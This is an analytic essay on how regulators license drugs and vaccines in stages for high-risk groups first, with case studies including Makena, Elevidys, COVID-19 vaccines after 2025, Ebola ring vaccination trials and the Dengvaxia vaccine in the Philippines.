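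A surrogate endpoint leaves largely unknown what share of deaths or injuries a drug prevents. A very sick patient can often accept that uncertainty, but a drug that prevents none isn't worth taking, however dangerous the disease. A surrogate can improve even when the drug prevents almost no deaths or injuries, as CD4 counts did in people with HIV who took zidovudine before they had symptoms.

Makena, a hormone injection for pregnant women who had already had a premature baby, shows how long a mistaken approval can last. The FDA gave it accelerated approval in February 2011 because it reduced births before 37 weeks, a surrogate for the baby's health. American women could then get the drug from their doctors and had little reason to risk a placebo, so most of the confirmatory trial's roughly 1,700 participants came from Russia and Ukraine. In 2019 the trial showed no benefit. The manufacturer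 replied that the result didn't apply to American women, who were more likely to give birth early. The FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawal in 2020, the company asked for a hearing, and the approval ended in April 2023.

Makena was not an isolated case. In September 2022 the US health department's inspector general counted 104 accelerated approvals with unfinished confirmatory trials, including 35 with a trial past its planned completion date. Congress changed the law that December. The FDA can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it approves the drug, which matters because recruiting is much easier while patients can't get the drug any other way. Companies must report on the trial's progress every six months, and the agency has a shorter procedure for withdrawing approval. The reform does not address poorly chosen surrogates.

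### Antibiotics for a limited population

The patients who most need new antibiotics have infections that resist older drugs, and there are often too few of them for a large trial. The 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016 lets the FDA approve an antibacterial or antifungal drug for a small, defined group with a serious infection and few other options. The agency can accept smaller or shorter trials and weighs benefit against harm in that group alone, even if the same data would not justify wider use. The label must carry the words "Limited Population", and the company must send the FDA its advertising 30 days before using it.

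Pretomanid, a tuberculosis drug, was approved through this route in 2019. Its main trial gave it, along with two other drugs, to 109 South Africans whose tuberculosis resisted nearly every drug or who couldn't tolerate the usual treatment. The trial had no comparison group. Six months after treatment ended, 95 of the 107 patients whom researchers could assess had a successful result, whereas earlier treatments had usually failed to cure this form of the disease. However, 81% of the patients suffered nerve damage, mostly from linezolid, one of the other two drugs.

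The next group had less resistant tuberculosis and better alternative treatments, so a trial without a comparison group would not have been enough. Researchers ran a randomised trial of a new combination with less linezolid and a fourth drug. About 11% of patients on it died, relapsed, stopped treatment or had another poor outcome, compared with 48% on standard care. In late 2022 the World Health Organization recommended the combination for most people aged 14 and over with tuberculosis that resists the main drugs. As with heart valves, the treatment had improved between the stages and was tested separately in the second group.

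### Adaptive licensing

Neither American route sets out how a drug should move from its first group to the next. *Adaptive licensing* (Eichler, Oye and colleagues, 2012) proposed that regulators plan this from the start. Hans-Georg Eichler was then the European Medicines Agency's senior medical officer. The paper criticises ordinary licensing for turning an experimental drug into a fully vetted one at a single moment, and instead describes rounds of data gathering, each followed by a new decision about the licence.

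*From adaptive licensing to adaptive pathways* (Eichler, Baird and colleagues, 2015) describes the steps. A company first shows, often in small trials, that its drug does more good than harm in a defined group, typically one with a high unmet need. Regulators license it for that group and insurers agree to pay. The company then collects further evidence under a plan it accepted beforehand, from trials in other groups and from the records of patients in ordinary care. At fixed points the regulator widens, keeps or narrows the licence. Companies usually do the reverse, which the paper calls "big-to-small": they seek the broadest licence they can get and look at particular groups later, often to compete with a rival product.

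The expected benefit must still exceed the expected harm at every step, but how sure the regulator has to be of this changes. Eichler and colleagues would accept a reasoned balance of probabilities with continued monitoring, and they expect the acceptable amount of doubt to differ between patient groups.

They also argue that early access is as urgent for slow diseases as for fast ones. Suppose 1,000 people a year reach the stage of an illness beyond which no treatment helps. If a treatment is delayed by two years, 2,000 people lose their chance of benefiting, whether the illness took one year or thirty to reach that stage. This is correct, but it leaves out how fast the evidence arrives. When a disease kills within a year, a trial can soon show whether a drug prevents deaths. In Alzheimer's disease, which they also discuss, treatment may have to begin 15 to 20 years before symptoms. Regulators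 would have to license such a drug on the basis of a surrogate outcome that nobody could check for decades, and each year's patients would take it without knowing whether it worked.

The other main argument for these licences rests on safety monitoring. Doctors needed about 10,000 cases worldwide to connect thalidomide with malformed babies, but only three to link natalizumab, a multiple sclerosis drug, to a brain infection. Swedish regulators began investigating a 2009 pandemic flu vaccine after six reports of narcolepsy. Eichler and colleagues distinguish a drug's inherent risk, which is fixed, from its realised risk, the number of people it injures before somebody intervenes. They expect narrow licences with good monitoring to reduce realised risk, even though regulators would start with less data.

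Whether a narrow initial licence reduces the number of people injured depends on whether regulators need time or a certain number of reports to notice the harm. Say a drug injures 1 in 1,000 people. If regulators need a year to recognise the problem, a licence that reaches 200,000 people in that year allows 200 injuries, and one that reaches 10,000 allows 10. But if they act on the sixth report, six people are injured under either licence, and the narrow one only takes longer to reach that number. So starting narrow protects people best against harms that are slow to appear or hard to recognise. Eichler and colleagues concede that monitoring is still poor at detecting small increases in common events, such as heart attacks in people with diabetes.

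### What the European pilot found

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) piloted the idea on drugs that companies were already developing. Besides staged licensing, it wanted early involvement of patients and of those who decide on payment, and an evidence-collection plan that would become legally binding once the drug was licensed. EMA considered most of the 62 applications unsuitable and told those companies to follow the traditional route. Of the 18 proposals that reached detailed meetings, six went on to receive joint advice from EMA and the national bodies that judge whether a drug is worth its price, and one received ordinary scientific advice.

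The agency concluded that all these parties could agree on a plan. It also listed unsolved problems, chiefly how to collect reliable evidence from everyday care. Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care, which assesses drugs for the public insurance system, thought the EMA report confirmed its fears, because neither the companies nor the agency seemed to know how to use such data. ISDB, MiEF and NCC (2016), three groups that campaign for independent information about medicines, called the pilot a failure and complained that commercial secrecy hid the details. They also noted the agency's admission that few companies had submitted proper plans for pricing and reimbursement.

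The pilot was a planning exercise, so calling it a failure would be too strong. But it ended while the drugs were still in development, so it produced no evidence on the central question of whether a narrow first licence protects patients, or on whether regulators narrow a licence when the results are bad.

### Keeping the next group out

In the United States, a drug's licence limits what the company may advertise, but doctors can legally prescribe the drug to patients the licence doesn't cover. This is called off-label use. The next group of patients can therefore start taking a drug before any regulator has approved it for them, and because nobody follows these patients systematically, researchers learn little from their experience.

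Eichler and colleagues accept that staged licensing needs the political will to restrict the use of approved drugs, which runs against American medical custom. They suggest that insurers could help, for example by making doctors seek permission before prescribing an expensive drug, and that staged licensing could start with diseases that only a few specialist centres treat. These measures could well work for a costly cancer drug but would do little for a vaccine that any pharmacy stocks.

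A drug with thin evidence often costs as much as one with good evidence, and insurers fear having to keep paying for it if it disappoints. They can sign contracts that tie the price to the results, or that cover the drug only while patients' data are being collected for a study. European insurers have signed many of these, but according to the paper there were few precedents for changing prices or patient groups quickly when new data arrived.

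Withdrawing a drug can be harder than refusing to license it, because patients already taking it may believe it is keeping them alive. Eichler and colleagues admit that withdrawal is politically hard, and propose agreeing in advance on the evidence and the timetable so that a company has less room to dispute what a bad result means. Makena's history suggests that a company with sales to protect will still find ways to dispute it, which is why the shorter American procedure for withdrawal matters.

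### Covid-19 vaccines after the emergency

In May 2025 the FDA applied the high-risk-first principle to COVID-19 vaccines, which most Americans had already received. Marty Makary, its commissioner, and Vinay Prasad, its head of vaccines, announced that the evidence required would depend on recipients' risk. According to Patient Care's *FDA Narrows COVID-19 Vaccine Access to High-Risk Groups*, for people at high risk the agency would still accept proof that an updated vaccine raises antibody levels. For healthy people under 65, it would require randomised trials that measured outcomes such as illness, hospital admission and death.

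That August the FDA limited the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine to people aged 65 and over and to those aged 5 to 64 with a condition that raises their risk. The company had asked for it to cover everyone aged five and over. In *Center Director Decisional Memo*, Prasad (2025) explains why he disagreed with parts of his staff's review. He argued that the chance of dying from an infection had fallen about tenfold since Omicron, so healthy people had little to gain from vaccination. He considered studies comparing vaccinated with unvaccinated people unreliable because the two groups differ in their health and habits. The vaccine was also known to cause myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, and might have other harms that would take 10 or 20 years to appear.

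The net-benefit rule supports the split up to a point. Prasad cites a 2022 estimate that infection killed fewer than 7 in 100,000 adults under 73 without other illnesses. If a dose halved that risk, it would prevent at most 3.5 deaths per 100,000 infections, so a fairly rare harm could cancel the gain. In a group with a hundred times the risk, the dose would have to prevent only 0.5% of deaths to outweigh the same harm, and antibodies don't need to be a very good surrogate to justify expecting an effect that small.

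The argument about distant harms is weaker. The trials the FDA demanded would not have settled it, because a trial lasting a season or two can't detect an injury that takes 20 years to develop. The argument also applies to some people the FDA kept on the label, such as six-year-olds with asthma, who can't ignore a harm 20 years away as an 80-year-old can.

Pfizer and BioNTech agreed to test the vaccine against a placebo in 25,000 to 30,000 healthy adults aged 50 to 64. By the estimate that Prasad cites, about one person in the placebo half would have died even if all of them had caught the virus. The trial could therefore measure only illness and perhaps hospital admissions. According to Cyprus Mail's *Pfizer, BioNTech halt US COVID vaccine study after recruitment struggles* (2026), the companies stopped enrolling in March 2026 because too few people had joined. An executive at one contractor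 said that more than 80% of volunteers failed the first health check because of conditions such as high blood pressure and diabetes. At that rate, the trial needed at least 125,000 volunteers to fill 25,000 places.

ABC News' *FDA approves updated COVID vaccines. Here's what you need to know* (2026) lists asthma, diabetes, pregnancy and mental health conditions among those that qualify a younger person for the vaccine. With criteria that broad, fairly few younger people may be healthy enough to be excluded, and many of the 8,000 to 12,000 Americans aged 50 to 64 who were still dying of Covid-19 each year probably qualified already.

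By late August 2026 the licences had not widened. The FDA approved that season's vaccines for the same kinds of people, and on 27 August it released Moderna from its placebo trial in healthy 50- to 64-year-olds. FDA's *Supplement Approval* (2026) cites "operational and feasibility challenges". Moderna must instead study how long the vaccine's protein persists in the body and re-examine its old trials for clusters of symptoms after vaccination. Neither study can show whether a healthy 55-year-old is better off with the vaccine. When Pfizer stopped its trial, Jesse Goodman, a former FDA chief scientist, had warned that without data the FDA might not approve vaccines for this age group.

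The best remaining hope of an answer is a Danish trial of Moderna's vaccine. The trial registry site ctis.eu lists it with a planned 275,000 participants aged 50 to 64 who have no risk factors, and recruitment has ended. The trial compares vaccination with no vaccination and counts infections that lead people to seek medical care. Nobody gets a placebo, so people who know they have been vaccinated may be slower to see a doctor, which would make the vaccine look more effective than it is.

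Early opinion on the framework was divided. A 2025 NEJM commentary pointed out that it brought the United States closer to other countries' practice. CHOP's *Do we need more placebo-controlled trials* agreed with Makary and Prasad that the public had lost trust in vaccines but disputed their account of the cause. In practice, the licence excluded fewer people than its wording suggests. Announcing the 2025 approvals, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. said the vaccines were available to all patients who chose them after consulting their doctors (RAPS, *FDA approves updated COVID vaccines*, 2025). A year later, insurers were still indicating that they would pay for them (Dillinger, *FDA approves updated COVID-19 vaccines*, 2026).

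In 2026 the FDA similarly split its approval of Moderna's mRNA flu vaccine by age. In February Prasad declined to review the vaccine, and officials objected that the company should have compared it with a high-dose flu shot in people aged 65 and over. Moderna then proposed full approval for people aged 50 to 64 and accelerated approval for those 65 and over, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The FDA agreed in August. Consultant360 (2026) reports that the approval for the younger group was based on a trial of 40,805 people, while the approval for the older group was based on immune responses in 2,992 people, with a confirmatory trial to follow. The FDA therefore approved the vaccine on weaker evidence for the people most likely to die of flu, as the net-benefit rule would allow. But older people already had a good flu vaccine, so they stood to lose less by waiting than their death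 rate suggests.

### Sarepta's gene therapy

Duchenne muscular dystrophy is an inherited disease that affects almost only boys. Their muscles lack a protective protein called dystrophin, and most need a wheelchair by their early teens and die in their twenties or thirties. Elevidys, made by the American company Sarepta Therapeutics, uses a modified virus to carry a gene for a shortened form of the protein into the muscles. It is given as a single infusion and has a list price of $3.2 million.

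| Date | Who could receive it | Evidence behind the decision |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Boys aged 4 and 5 who could walk (accelerated approval) | The short protein appeared in their muscles. A placebo trial of 41 boys missed its main goal, though the youngest seemed to benefit |
| June 2024 | Patients aged 4 and over who could walk (full approval) | A placebo trial of 125 boys aged 4 to 7 missed its main goal but favoured the drug on some timed tests |
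| June 2024 | Patients aged 4 and over who could not walk (accelerated approval) | The short protein appeared in the muscles of a small number of such patients |
| November 2025 | Only patients aged 4 and over who could walk | Two patients who could not walk had died of liver failure |

In the larger trial, boys on Elevidys gained 2.6 points in a year on a 34-point movement scale, and boys on placebo gained 1.9, a difference that could be due to chance. The treated boys did get up from the floor about 0.6 seconds faster than the placebo group. Peter Marks, then head of the FDA centre that regulates gene therapies, judged the whole body of evidence sufficient and overruled staff reviewers in both 2023 and 2024.

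The first licence for Elevidys covered the youngest boys, because the data looked best for them, rather than the higher-risk boys who can no longer walk and are closer to death. There was little reason to expect the benefit to carry over to this older group. By the time a boy loses the ability to walk, fat and scar tissue have replaced much of his muscle, and the new gene can't restore it. No trial had shown that Elevidys slowed the disease in these patients.

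Older patients probably also faced a higher risk of harm. Doctors set the dose by weight, so a teenager of 60 kilograms received about three times as many virus particles as a child of 20 kilograms. The liver takes up much of the virus and grows more slowly than the rest of the body, so each gram of an older patient's liver may have received more of it. This explanation is plausible but unproven. Small trials had little chance of revealing the danger. If a treatment kills 1 in 100 patients, a group of 30 has a 74% chance of including no deaths. Hundreds of younger boys had received the treatment safely by then, but their results were a poor guide to the risk for heavier patients with more advanced illness.

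Sarepta reported the first death, of a 16-year-old, in March 2025 and the second in June, when it stopped supplying Elevidys to patients who couldn't walk. In July it emerged that a 51-year-old man had died of liver failure in a trial of another Sarepta gene therapy that used the same virus. The FDA asked the company to halt all shipments of Elevidys. Sarepta refused, then agreed three days later, and before the end of July the agency let it resume supplying patients who could walk. Since November, 17 months after the licence was widened, the label has carried the FDA's most prominent type of warning.

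In July 2025, European regulators had much the same trial results and recommended against any licence, because the main trial had not shown an effect on movement. Sarepta has planned to test whether sirolimus, a drug that suppresses the immune system, can prevent the liver damage in patients who can't walk. Even if it does, the FDA would still need evidence that the gene therapy helps these patients.

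## Ebola vaccination of contacts during an outbreak

Widening a licence in steps takes years, but a person exposed to Ebola usually falls ill within three weeks or not at all, so an unproven vaccine can help only if someone decides within days to offer it. In 2014, the largest Ebola epidemic on record was spreading through Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone, and doctors had no licensed vaccine or drug for the disease. By 2016 the epidemic had infected more than 28,000 people and killed more than 11,300.

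### The dispute over untreated groups

In the summer of 2014 two American aid workers who had caught Ebola in Liberia received ZMapp, a mixture of antibodies that nobody had tested in people. Both recovered, but without a comparison group nobody could tell whether the drug had helped. Critics asked why some of the few doses had gone to foreigners. On 11 August the World Health Organization (WHO) convened an ethics panel. *Ethical considerations for use of unregistered interventions for Ebola virus disease (EVD)* (WHO, 2014) reports that the panel agreed it was ethical in this outbreak to offer unproven interventions under certain conditions, such as informed consent, freedom to refuse and community involvement. The members also agreed unanimously that there was a "moral duty" to test these interventions in the best trials possible.

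People disagreed about whether the trials needed an untreated group, which the best trials usually have. That October, in *The Lancet*, a group of doctors and ethicists objected to randomly assigning Ebola patients to usual care, much as AIDS activists had objected to placebos. FDA officials defended the practice in *The New England Journal of Medicine*. Survival varied between clinics and improved as staff learned to replace lost fluids, so a useless drug could seem to work when compared with earlier patients' results, and a harmful one could go unnoticed where half the patients died anyway.

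The objection to an untreated group is much stronger for treatments than for vaccines, because a patient who already had Ebola had about an even chance of dying. In the Guinean vaccine trial described below, about 1 in 110 of the people living around a patient caught the disease.

### Emergency use outside trials

WHO later turned the panel's advice into a framework called monitored emergency use of unregistered and experimental interventions, or MEURI. Under its 2016 guidance, doctors may use an unproven intervention outside a trial only if no proven one exists and researchers can't start a trial immediately. Laboratory or animal data must suggest that it works, and qualified advisers must judge that its likely benefits outweigh its risks. National authorities and an ethics committee must approve its use, and staff need the means to limit the risks. Each patient must consent, and doctors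 must record the results and share them quickly. Mastroleo, Upshur and Ahmad (2022) grouped these conditions for WHO under justification, oversight, consent and contribution to evidence in *Emergency use of unproven clinical interventions outside clinical trials*.

The framework also restricts doctors. Epidemic Ethics (2022) reports Ignacio Mastroleo's argument that authorities must forbid unproven interventions that are likely to cause harm, even in an emergency. The same post notes that many ethics committees don't know the framework well.

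Schaefer (2024) describes MEURI as something of a middle ground between the ethics of treatment and the ethics of research. Records of patients treated under it seldom show whether the treatment worked. Doctors in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) gave several experimental Ebola drugs under the framework from August 2018. That November, researchers began randomly assigning patients to one of four drugs, with no untreated group. About half of the patients given remdesivir or ZMapp, the most sought-after Ebola drug in 2014, died within 28 days, compared with about a third of those given either of two newer antibody treatments.

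### The ring trial in Guinea

Researchers testing an Ebola vaccine in Guinea found another way to avoid an untreated group, which was to vaccinate the comparison group later. *The ring vaccination trial* explains that they could have given that group a placebo, but that national and international opinion would not accept leaving vulnerable people unprotected while a promising vaccine was available. The vaccine, rVSV-ZEBOV, is a live animal virus altered to carry an Ebola protein, and it had protected monkeys.

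Henao-Restrepo, Camacho and colleagues (2017), in *Efficacy and effectiveness of an rVSV- vectored vaccine in preventing Ebola virus disease*, describe the procedure:

1. Within a day or two of a laboratory confirming a case, a team visited the patient's home area and asked the community for permission to work there.
2. A second team listed the patient's contacts, meaning people who had lived with, visited or nursed the patient or prepared the body for burial. It added the contacts' own contacts, mostly neighbours. The people on the list, typically about 80, made up one ring.
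3. Once the list was closed, a random sequence assigned the whole ring to vaccination either at once or 21 days later.
4. Another team asked the eligible people for their consent and told them the ring's assignment at the end of that process. People under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding women and the severely ill were not eligible.
5. The national surveillance system, working separately from the trial, looked for new cases. The main analysis counted only those that began on day 10 or later, because people who fell ill sooner had probably caught the virus before the vaccine could work.

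| | Vaccinated at once | Vaccinated after 21 days |
|---|---|---|
| Rings | 51 | 47 |
| People listed | 4,539 | 4,557 |
| Eligible | 3,232 | 3,096 |
| Agreed at the first visit | 2,151 | 1,435 |
| Received the vaccine | 2,119 | 2,041 |
| Cases in days 0–9, all eligible people | 20 | 21 |
| Cases from day 10 | 0 among the vaccinated | 16 among all eligible people |

The two sets of rings had almost equal numbers of cases in the first nine days, which suggests that they had faced similar risk. From day 10, the vaccine's estimated efficacy was 100%, with a 95% confidence interval from 68.9% to 100%.

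The 16 cases occurred in only seven rings, and cases within a ring are not independent, because one person may infect another. A cautious analysis therefore counts rings rather than cases. If the vaccine had no effect and the seven affected rings were distributed at random among the 98, all seven would be in the delayed group with a probability of about 1 in 220.

The side effects were mostly mild. About 54% of the 5,837 people vaccinated reported at least one in the first two weeks, usually headache, fatigue or muscle pain. Doctors linked three serious events to the vaccine, one of them only possibly, and all three patients recovered. By the rule of three, the vaccine's true death rate was probably below about 51 per 100,000. In the delayed rings, about 517 eligible people per 100,000 caught Ebola from day 10, and about half of such patients die, so a fully effective vaccine would save roughly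 260 lives per 100,000. Vaccinating rings was therefore clearly justified even if the vaccine's death rate was at that upper limit. Across the three countries, about 0.13% of people caught Ebola during the entire epidemic, so vaccinating everybody would have saved at most 65 lives per 100,000, and far fewer by 2015, when the epidemic was fading.

### Doubts about the 100%

On 31 July 2015 the trial's independent safety board recommended that every new ring get the vaccine immediately. The interim result had missed the protocol's strict statistical threshold for stopping early, but the board also considered how few cases were left to recruit from. Trials that stop at an impressive interim result tend to exaggerate the benefit, because they are more likely to stop when chance has made the treatment look better than it is.

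Finding no cases where few were expected is also weak evidence of complete protection. At the rate seen in the delayed rings, the 2,119 people vaccinated immediately would have had about 11 cases without the vaccine. A vaccine that was 80% effective would still have produced zero cases about one time in nine, and more often after accounting for clustering.

The main comparison also compared people who accepted the vaccine with everyone eligible in the delayed rings, including people who refused or were away. At the first visit, 67% of eligible people agreed in the immediate rings and 46% in the delayed ones, probably because some had learned or guessed their ring's assignment before deciding. Henao-Restrepo and colleagues therefore ran a stricter comparison that included only people in the delayed rings who had agreed at the first visit. There were still 0 cases in the immediate group and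 10 in the delayed group, but the 10 came from only four rings. If the vaccine had no effect, all four affected rings would be in the delayed group by chance about one time in twenty.

Comparing whole rings, including the unvaccinated, gave an estimated 64.6% reduction in cases, but the trial was too small to make that estimate precise. A committee of the US National Academies, which reviewed the epidemic's trials in 2017, thought the vaccine probably gave some protection but considered the amount very uncertain. The committee was right to distrust the figure of 100%, but later evidence from the DRC suggests it was too pessimistic about the vaccine.

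### A lottery among people who are all in danger

Everyone in the Guinea trial belonged to the high-risk group, and a lottery decided only whether they were offered the vaccine immediately or three weeks later. The people who waited were therefore a fair comparison group. The evidence also applied directly to the people likely to need the vaccine next, the contacts of the next Ebola patient. In the heart-valve trials, by contrast, the first group was sicker than the next, so each new group needed its own trial.

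Unlike the low-risk people in models of waiting, contacts had little reason to hold back and watch others, because most of their danger fell within the three weeks when they would have been waiting. Still, 1,104 people in the delayed rings who had not agreed to vaccination at the first visit agreed on day 21, perhaps because they had had time to think or had heard how others fared.

Among the people whose vaccination was delayed, ten who had agreed at the first visit fell ill from day 10 onwards, and about half of them would be expected to die. Immediate vaccination would probably have prevented most of these infections. Two other trials in the region, a placebo trial in Liberia and one in Sierra Leone that assigned health workers to immediate or later vaccination, could not measure efficacy. *Development of Pandemic Vaccines* explains that the outbreak was waning by the time they began,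 so only the Guinean trial, which followed the virus from case to case, recorded enough infections. Even that trial missed most cases, because 281 of the 476 in Guinea while it ran never had a ring drawn around them.

### The Democratic Republic of the Congo

When Ebola flared up again in Guinea in March 2016, health workers vaccinated about 1,500 people in rings under expanded access, which allows the use of an unlicensed product outside a trial. *Ring vaccination with rVSV-ZEBOV under expanded access* describes that response. The DRC used the same approach on a far larger scale in an outbreak that began in August 2018. More than 230,000 people there had received the vaccine by November 2019, when European regulators licensed it as Ervebo. American regulators licensed it in December.

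No one in the DRC was randomly assigned to delayed vaccination, because the Guinean result had made a delay hard to defend, so researchers had to use weaker methods to assess the vaccine. WHO based its early estimate of 97.5% protection on a comparison between cases among vaccinated people and the number it would have expected without vaccination. A later study compared the vaccination histories of people who tested positive and negative for Ebola at treatment centres, and estimated protection at 84%, with a range from 70% to 92%. Among people who caught Ebola, 25% of the vaccinated died, compared with 56% of the unvaccinated. People who accept a vaccine may also seek care sooner, which could explain part of that gap.

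The vaccine didn't end the outbreak quickly. About 3,470 people caught Ebola and nearly 2,300 died before it ended in June 2020. Armed attacks and mistrust kept health teams away from some areas, and teams can't vaccinate the contacts of a patient nobody has reported.

### Pregnant women

The Guinean trial excluded pregnant women because the vaccine contains a live virus that might reach the fetus. The DRC's programme initially had the same rule, although Ebola kills most infected pregnant women and almost always ends the pregnancy. Critics said the policy was protecting women to death. In February 2019 WHO's vaccine advisers backed offering the vaccine to pregnant and breastfeeding women under a research protocol, and later that year the DRC began vaccinating pregnant women past the first trimester.

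The little evidence available came from women who turned out to be pregnant when they were vaccinated or who conceived soon afterwards. In the Sierra Leone trial, 14 of 31 such women lost the pregnancy, compared with 11 of 33 unvaccinated women. The difference could easily be due to chance, but it is also compatible with a real harm.

A vaccine that raised the risk of miscarriage by even two percentage points would have added more risk to the pregnancy of a patient's neighbour than it removed, because she had less than a 1% chance of catching Ebola. It might still have been worth taking to protect her own life. The same vaccine would have been worth taking for a woman who had nursed an infected relative at home, because about one in eight household contacts catches the disease. Excluding all pregnant women therefore made least sense for those in most danger, who also had the best reason to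 decide for themselves.

### Uganda and the Sudan virus

Several related viruses cause Ebola disease, and Ervebo targets only the one that caused the West African epidemic. Global Health NOW (2025) reports that existing vaccines don't work against Sudan virus, which kills up to half of patients. When Uganda had an outbreak of it in 2022, candidate vaccines arrived after the last patient had recovered. Officials kept the plans, which MyJoyOnline reports helped make a trial possible in the next outbreak.

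Uganda declared that outbreak on 30 January 2025. Four days later, researchers began a randomised ring trial of a vaccine made by the non-profit IAVI. The first ring contained about 40 people around the first confirmed patient, a health worker. The outbreak ended in April after 14 confirmed or probable cases, too few to show whether the vaccine worked. *Designs for Vaccine Studies* notes that ring trials can pause between outbreaks and resume in the next, so the work may still be useful.

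### The 2026 outbreak of Bundibugyo virus

A much larger outbreak, of Bundibugyo virus, which the DRC declared on 15 May 2026, has revived the argument of 2014. No vaccine was licensed against this virus, so the question was whether to use Ervebo. Clinical Trials Arena reports that WHO's expert panel had no safety concerns about testing it but expected it to protect only modestly against illness and transmission, and perhaps more against death. On 31 August WHO (2026) advised countries to use Ervebo only within research protocols and called for a randomised ring trial.

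That trial, Tumaini, gave its first dose in October. By 21 October the DRC had confirmed 9,552 cases and 4,602 deaths, according to Epicentre's *First participant vaccinated in pivotal Phase 2/3 Bundibugyo vaccine trial in DRC* (2026). The first vaccine designed for Bundibugyo virus, from the University of Oxford and the Serum Institute of India, entered the trial on 30 November. By then confirmed cases had passed 12,100, according to CEPI's *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (2026). CEPI, a coalition that funds epidemic vaccines, is paying for the trial.

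Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), which helps to run the trial, wants the research-only restriction lifted. It argues in Epicentre's *Waiting Is Not an Option* (2026) that the trial will enrol only a small share of the contacts who could benefit. For an individual contact, the net-benefit rule supports MSF's position. Ervebo's benefit may not carry over to another virus, but its harm should, because the vaccine is the same and the people are similar. If Bundibugyo contacts face the same danger as those in Guinea, about 260 deaths per 100,000, and the vaccine kills 1 in 100,000, it needs to prevent only about 0.4% of those deaths to be worth taking.

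WHO is cautious because of the possible effects on other people. As with zidovudine, easy access outside the trial could discourage people from joining it, and people who wrongly believe they are protected may take more risks around the sick. If Ervebo did not work, health workers would have spent months on it during an epidemic.

MSF's argument is strongest for nurses and burial teams, because a trial that recruits contacts doesn't need them as a comparison group. For contacts, it would be better to expand the trial than to vaccinate them outside it. The DRC confirmed about 64 cases a day between 21 October and 30 November. A trial that formed a ring of contacts around one in ten of those cases would match the Guinean trial's 98 rings in about 15 days, though it would need many more rings to detect the modest protection the experts expect.

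### Consent and fairness

Someone who has just lost a relative to Ebola may agree to anything that offers hope. If so, the people with the most to gain from an unproven vaccine are also the least able to consent freely.

People with only bad options can still choose freely; otherwise no dying patient could consent to surgery. Consent fails when people misunderstand the offer, when someone pressures them, or when their care depends on saying yes. The Guinean team read the information aloud in local languages to people who couldn't read, and an independent witness signed beside their fingerprints. Asking the community first could have created pressure to join, but in the immediate rings 728 people did not give consent and 32 withdrew it, together nearly a quarter of those eligible. After the interim results became public, about 84% of eligible people in the new rings got the vaccine, up from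 66%. Part of the rise came from admitting children aged 6 and over, but people also seem to have been weighing the evidence rather than accepting anything out of desperation.

In Guinea, fear was at least as big a problem as desperation. In September 2014, villagers in Womey killed eight members of a delegation that had come to talk about Ebola. Henao-Restrepo and colleagues recall that potential participants worried about a vaccine made by foreigners.

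The second objection is that poor communities bear the risk of testing products for everyone else. In this case, healthy volunteers in Europe, North America and Africa took the earliest doses, so those communities were not the first to bear the risk. In Geneva, 11 of 51 volunteers developed arthritis, and researchers there then lowered the dose. The trial's participants stood to benefit directly, and the vaccine later went to people in the same position in Guinea and the DRC. The objection would be much stronger if researchers had tested a vaccine on Guinean villagers mainly to protect travellers.

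The greater unfairness was that nobody tested the vaccine in people until the epidemic of 2014, although scientists had shown by 2005 that it protected monkeys. Bundibugyo virus, which scientists identified in 2007, was neglected in the same way. Gavi's *Can two new vaccines help turn the tide against Bundibugyo Ebola?* (2026) explains that researchers considered it rare and worked on the more common virus instead. They could have tested the safety of a Bundibugyo vaccine in healthy volunteers at any time in the following 19 years. They would then have had one ready in May 2026, as they did in Uganda, and could have formed the first ring within days.

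## The dengue vaccine in the Philippines

Unlike the people vaccinated around an Ebola patient, the Filipino schoolchildren who received the first dengue vaccine in 2016 differed in what the vaccine could do for them. It protected most of them, but it made severe dengue more likely in those who had never caught the virus. Nobody tested the children for past infection before vaccinating them.

### Why a second infection is often worse

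Mosquitoes spread dengue, which has four types. Most infections cause no symptoms. The rest usually cause fever, headache and aching muscles, but a few lead to severe dengue, in which blood vessels leak and the patient can go into shock. WHO's *Dengue vaccine* (2016) reports that good care has cut the death rate among hospital patients from as much as 20% to below 1%.

Someone who recovers from one type of dengue is immune to it for a long time, and to the other three for about two years. After that, a second infection with a different type is more likely than the first to cause severe illness, about seven times as likely in one estimate. The leading explanation is antibody-dependent enhancement, in which antibodies left over from the first infection attach to the new type without disabling it and so help it enter immune cells. *Vaccine-enhanced disease*, an ethics paper, puts the chance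 of severe dengue in a second infection at 2–5%. Third and fourth infections are usually mild, so people who have had dengue exactly once are in the most danger.

The French company Sanofi Pasteur made the first licensed dengue vaccine, CYD-TDV, and sold it as Dengvaxia. It contains four weakened viruses, one for each type of dengue, and people receive three doses over a year. The vaccine can take the place of the dangerous second infection in a child who has had dengue once. But if a child has never had dengue, the vaccine can act like a silent first infection, so that the child's first real infection behaves like the dangerous second one.

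### The third year of the trials

Sanofi tested the vaccine against a placebo in two phase 3 trials, one with 10,275 children aged 2–14 in Asia and the other with 20,869 aged 9–16 in Latin America. Two-thirds of the children got the vaccine. Over the first 25 months, it prevented about 60% of dengue illness. Among children aged 9 and over, it prevented 81% of hospital admissions and 93% of severe cases.

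In the third year, 15 vaccinated children aged 2–5 went to hospital with dengue, compared with one in the placebo group. Adjusted for the larger vaccine group, the rate was about 7.5 times as high, although with so few cases the true ratio could have been anywhere from slightly above one to over 300. In each of the first two years, the vaccinated children of that age had done slightly better.

Very young children might have been vulnerable because of their age (perhaps because their blood vessels are immature) or because fewer of them had already had dengue. Raising the minimum age would solve the problem if age was the cause, but if the cause was a lack of past infection, a 10-year-old who had never had dengue was in danger too.

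Only blood taken before the first dose could show whether a child had already had dengue, and researchers had collected it from only about 4,000 children. Wilder-Smith, Hombach and colleagues report in *Deliberations of the SAGE working group* that among never-infected children aged 2–8, 5.2% of the vaccinated and 2.9% of the unvaccinated went to hospital with dengue. At ages 9–16 the figures were 1.8% and 2.0%, which looked reassuring. But if 800 of the 4,000 were older children who had never had dengue, then at the rates that emerged later, about two of the vaccinated and probably none or one of the unvaccinated would have developed severe dengue, too few cases to reveal a doubling of the risk.

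Sanofi applied to sell the vaccine for people aged 9 and over, and the Philippines licensed it in December 2015.

### Targeting places instead of children

In April 2016 WHO's vaccine advisers recommended the vaccine only for places with a lot of dengue. They said that ideally at least 70% of the target age group would already have had dengue, and that countries should not use the vaccine where fewer than 50% had. In its position paper that July, WHO acknowledged that the vaccine might "theoretically" raise the risk of severe dengue in people of any age who had never been infected.

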